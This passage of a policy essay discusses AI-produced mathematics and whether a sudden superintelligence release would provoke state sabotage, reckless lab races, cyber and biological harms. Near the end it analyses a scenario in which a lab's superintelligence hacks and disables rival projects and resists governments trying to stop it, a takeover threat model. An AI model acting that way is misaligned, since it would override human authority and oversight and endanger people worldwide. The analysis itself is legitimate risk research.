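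OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results each came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech and colleagues valued very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

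One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge, but the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quoted Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal".

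The release also contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics. About 42% of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had to find any errors in the others themselves.

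Even a correct proof may teach people nothing until someone understands it. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". To find out what a central part of the proof claimed, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from statements scattered through the paper.

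If each manuscript takes two specialists three months to understand, understanding the whole release will take 361 years of human work. The model needed about 1,100 hours of computing for the 372 results, which is less than seven weeks if it worked on them one at a time. Specialists in different fields can read in parallel, and they will start with the papers they care about most. But in a narrow field, only a few people may know enough to follow a proof.

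Mathematicians organised quickly. Within two days, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had collected responses signed with names but no job titles or affiliations. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". On October 22 and 23, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to plan for the longer term. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for new ways to judge research and hire mathematicians, more support for students, and shared libraries of formal proofs maintained by experts.

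They also had some warning. OpenAI had approached several leading mathematicians about setting up an advisory board, but they instead formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which takes no money from AI companies. The group asked other mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received more than 600 replies. A week before the release, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked labs to publish significant results as soon as possible, explain how they chose the problems, and disclose how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It also asked them to help pay for the work of understanding the results.

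OpenAI followed some of this advice. It gave the total number of problems but published prompts for only ten of the proofs. The group had wanted the results in an archive that no AI lab controlled, but OpenAI put them in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was still looking at archives run by mathematicians, and it promised better citations and explanations in future.

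Publishing the results more slowly would have given people less to read each week but wasted other people's time. At ten problems a week, OpenAI would have needed more than eight months to release all 372. A doctoral student could have spent those months on a problem the company had already solved. AGMAI's advice to publish promptly makes sense for finished results, and a lab can follow it without releasing the model that produced them.

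AGMAI also objected to the private gap itself, and asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, even a company people hate, and that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had similar models. AGMAI's request is more reasonable than the AHM's complaint, because AGMAI asks for wider access to the models and doesn't try to reserve the problems for humans.

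The October release is a mild version of what SSI plans. Mathematicians knew the results were coming, had a public model strong enough to help read them, and could leave a difficult proof for later without anyone getting hurt. People could not safely put off dealing with the labs' discoveries about encryption.

Outsiders would have much less help checking the work of a lab that was two years ahead. The best public model would be 28 points weaker than the system that did the work. Moshkovitz had Astra, which OpenAI had released only a month earlier. With a two-year gap, she would have been more like someone using o1-mini to check Fable 5's work, with two years of unpublished results to get through.

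## Whether a sudden release would be destabilising

Mathematicians responded to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts by reading them and holding a meeting, but a government that learned in one day that a foreign company had a superintelligence might try to destroy it. Rival labs might drop their safety tests to catch up, and criminals might use the system before anyone had built a defence. These dangers have different causes, and a step that reduces one can make another worse.

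### Why a state might attack a lab

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival get superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. It argues that other states would therefore try to stop the project before it finished, by methods ranging from hacking that quietly spoils a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

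Because every state would expect this, the three men thought none would dare to try for a monopoly. They called the standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To maintain it, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the United States and China would have to watch each other's projects and talk to each other, and they should build data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

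Sutskever also thought that the scientists who built AGI would need protection once governments around the world badly wanted it, according to Fortune (2025). At a meeting at OpenAI in the summer of 2023, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, and added that nobody would have to use it. Futurism's *Hunker Down* recounts the exchange, which the journalist Karen Hao reported from the researcher's account in her book *Empire of AI*. She interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees for the book.

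The remark is one person's recollection of a meeting held a year before SSI existed, so it is poor evidence of SSI's plans. It suggests that Sutskever took the danger of attack seriously, though a bunker would protect only the researchers and not the computers.

### When sabotage would be worth the cost

A state's decision depends on four quantities. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works and *p* the chance, in the state's opinion, that the rival will succeed if left alone. Let *L* be the loss the state expects if the rival succeeds, and *C* the cost of acting, including any retaliation. Sabotage prevents an expected loss of *s* × *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

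*s* · *p* · *L* > *C*

Suppose a state would lose 100 if the lab succeeded, and sabotage would have an even chance of preventing this but would itself set the state back 20. The state should act once *p*, its estimate of the lab's chance of success, exceeds 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.4. While it gives a small, silent lab a 5% chance, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of only 2.5. If a leak then convinces it that the lab has almost finished, and *p* jumps to 0.9, the same operation would prevent an expected loss of 45. The state would then have a reason to attack, even though the lab itself had not changed.

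Gradual news can eventually have the same effect. If *p* starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.1 every six months, it passes 0.4 after two years, but the two governments can use that time to bargain.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, examine what they could do. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, an American policy institute, sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three approaches, and each changes a different part of the formula:

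| What the leading state does | Example of the effect | New threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the project by hiding, hardening or duplicating it | *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Threatens to retaliate | *C* rises from 20 to 40 | 0.8 |
| Reassures its rival, for instance by sharing the technology | *L* falls from 100 to 50 | 0.8 |

Any two of these would raise the threshold above 1, so no news about the lab could justify an attack. But all of them take time. A company cannot duplicate its data centres in a week, and a promise to share a superintelligence will not reassure a government that has only just learned of it.

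One advantage of complete surprise is that nobody attacks a project they haven't noticed. By the release, sabotage may be useless, because the lab could have copied the system to many places or the system might be able to defend itself. If *s* falls to 0.1, even a state that is certain of the threat would lose 20 by attacking to prevent an expected loss of 10. The worst time for the secret to come out is therefore shortly before the release, when a rival state would learn that the lab is close and that it will soon be too late to act.

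SSI might remain exposed to state intervention for longer, because Sutskever imagines releasing a learner that knows very little at first. A state that missed the system's development could still try to stop it during its first months at work.

How much a state loses by acting also varies a great deal. Mueller points out that a state that expects its attack to stay secret is hard to deter with threats. If a state loses only 2 by launching an untraceable hacking operation with a 20% chance of working, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.1. Rumours like those of August 2026 might be enough to raise *p* to that level.

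### RAND's objections

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat was not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the strike, and that if both sides adopted the policy anyway, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

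Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on the threat of a first strike to keep the peace.

The point about hundreds of targets hardly applies to SSI. A country's AI industry is large and has many duplicate parts, but SSI has about 50 employees and an idea that perhaps no one else understands. Mueller's list of possible attacks includes some that don't require a missile, such as assassination, sabotage and pressure on researchers.

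The point about timing applies more strongly to SSI than to any other lab. Governments can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers notes that better algorithms, new designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much and are much harder to see. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. SSI is betting on the kind of progress that spies are most likely to miss, so a foreign government's estimate of *p* would be little better than a guess. If that government attacked as soon as *p* passed 0.4, and its estimates were accurate on average, almost 60% of such attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway.

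Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that spies and military hackers already routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, and that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, which makes sabotage self-defence. This fairly answers the complaint that MAIM is aggressive, but it does not help a government decide whether a silent company is making such a bid.

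A government may also do better to steal the method than to sabotage the lab. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first, then steal what they learned and put it to better use. SSI's idea would be easy to steal, since one employee could carry it out of the building. A spy who could confirm that SSI was close to superintelligence might also be able to bring back the method, and a state that has the method has less reason to destroy the lab.

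### How large the loss would be

A state will take few risks to prevent a loss it can tolerate. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI will not let one nuclear power conquer another. To do that safely, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher at once, without a rehearsal. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. If Fearon is right, *L* is lower. If *L* were 30 instead of 100, the threshold for *p* in the first example would be 1.33, and sabotage would never be worthwhile.

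Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, but less so about a system that could manipulate leaders or the officers who guard nuclear weapons. He admits he has no answer to that, and treats it as a power so great that nuclear weapons would hardly be the main worry.

Leaders may not agree with Fearon, and Mueller thinks their beliefs will matter more than the truth. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of its AI. The company Safe Superintelligence would be doing nearly the opposite if it announced that it had built superintelligence.

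Mazarr is calmer because he expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce factories or weapons. No country would then gain total power in a single moment. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change this. A straight shot could make many small steps look like one threshold to everyone outside the lab, which would remove some of his reason for calm.

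Sarah Kreps blames instability mainly on an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, during which states misjudge one another. She therefore thinks a faster race might be safer if it is also more transparent. SSI's plan, if it works, would make the race faster but not more transparent.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another RAND study, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, judges the probability of a preventive attack to be low in absolute terms. It finds that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring a rapid, decisive and lasting advantage. The newsletter *Import AI 430* argues that this finding creates a problem for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

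Lesser attacks are more likely. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-off game and finds that both sabotage each other. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers they share, such as misuse or loss of control. A sudden release resembles the one-off game because neither side gets a second round in which to reward restraint. SSI would probably face theft, hacking or pressure on its staff, with a small chance that one of these leads to something worse.

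### Rival labs

Labs could respond by taking more risks with their own systems. Armstrong and colleagues model this behaviour. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

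The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. An *enmity* of *e* = 0 means a team does not care who wins, and *e* = 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is ahead by 1 has no chance. When the lead is small, any extra precaution would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. A large lead removes that temptation, because the second team would have to take so much risk to win that it would rather lose.

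The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2, which means that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as anything a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

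Secrecy makes a race between two teams much safer. If neither knows who is ahead, each has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would improve that chance too little to justify the extra risk. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning if it behaves like the others, so it has less to lose by cutting its own safety. Secrecy then lowers the danger by just seven percentage points. SSI is competing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese labs, so its secrecy probably adds little safety in this way.

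The uninformed teams in the model also know the range of possible capabilities, whereas real labs have to judge SSI by rumours.

The model ends when the first AI appears, so no one in it can react to a sudden release. That would be realistic if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage. But Sutskever expects several powerful AIs to appear at about the same time. In that case, the release would start a second race, in which every lab knew that the method existed and that it might lose customers and staff to SSI. A lab six months from a similar system would have a strong reason to try to finish in four.

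A surprise could also ruin agreements to go slowly. Suppose the large labs had accepted limits like those that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026, and SSI, which had not joined the agreement, then announced a superintelligence. The labs that had waited would conclude that they lost first place by waiting, and few would agree to wait again.

Lower enmity would help in every version of the race. Armstrong and colleagues write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the table, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the danger from 42% to 23%. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to AGI first. Whether or not OpenAI would still keep that promise, no lab can help a project if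 it learns of the project's progress only on the day of release.

### Markets, hackers and jobs

Financial markets would react within hours. A week after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected. SSI's method could raise the same fear on a larger scale. Sutskever told Patel that other companies had taken out "big loans" for computers to serve their customers. Lenders might not get their money back if a new kind of learner needed far less computing. But the learner might instead make much better use of the same chips, which would make them more valuable, and nobody would know on the first day which was true.

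However, a fall in share prices does not destroy factories, and Nvidia's shares recovered within months. Exchanges can halt trading, and central banks can lend to banks in trouble. The risk of market panic is a reason to announce a superintelligence carefully, but it is a weak argument against building one in private.

Recovering from a sudden release would be harder in computer security. Suppose criminals could use the new system to find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software within a week, and the bank needed 60 days to install a fix on all its machines. If both sides got the system on the same day, the bank would be exposed for 53 days. If the people who maintain its software got the system nine weeks earlier, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, the bank could be ready in time.

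The warnings about encryption in December 2026 followed the same reasoning on a larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concluded from the episode that AI will gain abilities nobody had listed in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. This lesson applies to SSI. A lead gives defenders time only if the leading lab uses it to warn them.

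SSI could warn software companies about flaws in private, keep the system on its own computers and refuse dangerous requests, all without giving up its plan to go straight to superintelligence. A closed release by one careful lab might be safer than a steady series of open models, which anyone can download and modify. But SSI would have to know what to warn people about, which may be hard because it plans to release a system whose skills will depend on what the system learns after release.

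Engineered pathogens are the hardest case. Fearon writes that if AI let everyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states, which have to fear retaliation. He hopes AI will be equally good at designing vaccines, but factories would still have to make them, and distributing them would take months.

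Patel told Sutskever that gradual access to superintelligence might spread out its effects and help people prepare. Retirement rates support this for jobs, which would change more slowly under a gradual release. If 4% of the people in an occupation retire each year and employers do not replace them, the occupation shrinks by a third in ten years without any dismissals, but by only 2% in six months. If a learner could do the work of every accountant within six months of its release, nearly all the accountants it replaced would have to look for new jobs at the same time, as would people in many similar occupations.

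Even a very sudden release is unlikely to cause mass unemployment within weeks, because few employers could replace workers that fast. They would need enough computing power and would have to reorganise their work, and regulators might object. The more immediate harm would come from people changing their plans. Students might abandon their training, and banks might stop lending to firms that they expected AI to replace.

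RAND warned in July 2026 that AI incidents could spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems and labour markets. It argued that a country able to withstand such disruption might do better in the long run than the one that reached advanced AI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would also make an attack less tempting. Mazarr would extend the idea to the whole of society, with stronger computer security, better protection of power and water supplies, and practice in working without them. These preparations would help whether superintelligence came suddenly or in steps, but governments that see no danger coming are unlikely to fund them.

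### Whether a decisive lead could end the race

There is also a case for a sudden release by one lab far ahead of the rest. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes full precautions when its lead is large enough, which removes the danger. A lab with a safe superintelligence might also use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. The system could find a reckless project and disable its computers without harming the staff, so no lab would gain anything by skipping precautions.

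A single sudden release might be less dangerous overall than releasing AI in steps, because a gradual release has no clear point at which the danger ends. Several labs may stay close in capability for years, and each year carries some risk. If the chance of a disaster is 5% a year, the world has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one.

The plan works only if the lab has aligned its system correctly, the people in control have a legitimate claim to use it, and nobody has successfully attacked the project beforehand. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 51%, which is worse than the ten-year race. At 85% each, it is 61%, which is slightly better. The comparison overstates the plan's danger, since an attack that only destroyed a data centre would not be a disaster for the world. But a small change in the estimates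 determines whether the plan is better or worse than the race, and critics doubt each condition.

The lab would have to get alignment right the first time, in a system that no outsider had used, and would immediately give that system the extreme task of shutting down every competing project. To do that, the system would need to break into well-defended computers and resist governments that tried to stop it. Those are the abilities that would make a misaligned system most dangerous. Sutskever warned Patel that people might dislike what a very powerful system did if it single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal.

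Nobody has given SSI's founders the authority to decide which laboratories other countries may run. They could hand control to the American government, but China would not regard that as legitimate, and insiders at SSI or in the government might keep the power for themselves. Fearon doubts that any system of accountability could be strong enough to trust even one's own government with this much power. Mowshowitz thinks that even if someone built an aligned superintelligence, every known way of keeping people in charge of the future looks bad in some respect.

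Secrecy could protect the project from attack until its release, but the project would lose the outside checks that would make correct alignment more likely. The lab's home government might also start the violence. Burdette and Demelash found that a preventive attack was more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A superintelligence that ended the race by force would be attacking to preserve a monopoly.

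The lead might also not be decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that being a week ahead would not by itself give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Fearon thinks that even an enormous economic and military lead would not allow a country to coerce North Korea on a matter North Korea considered vital. A government with nuclear weapons might consider its AI programme vital. The leader might also not know how strong it was. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a war between AI systems could involve weapons and tactics nobody has seen yet.

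The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years after 1945. In 1946 it proposed to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had the only bombs. Superintelligence might give its owner more ways to enforce such an offer than the bomb did, and a fast takeoff might give rivals much less than four years to catch up, but they would have the same reason to refuse.

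Sutskever has not said that he wants SSI to have this kind of power. He told Patel that an AI running on a continent-sized computer cluster would be extremely powerful, but SSI will have far less computing power than that. He hoped for some way to restrain systems that strong, or for "some kind of agreement", which a lab that could overrule everyone else would not need.
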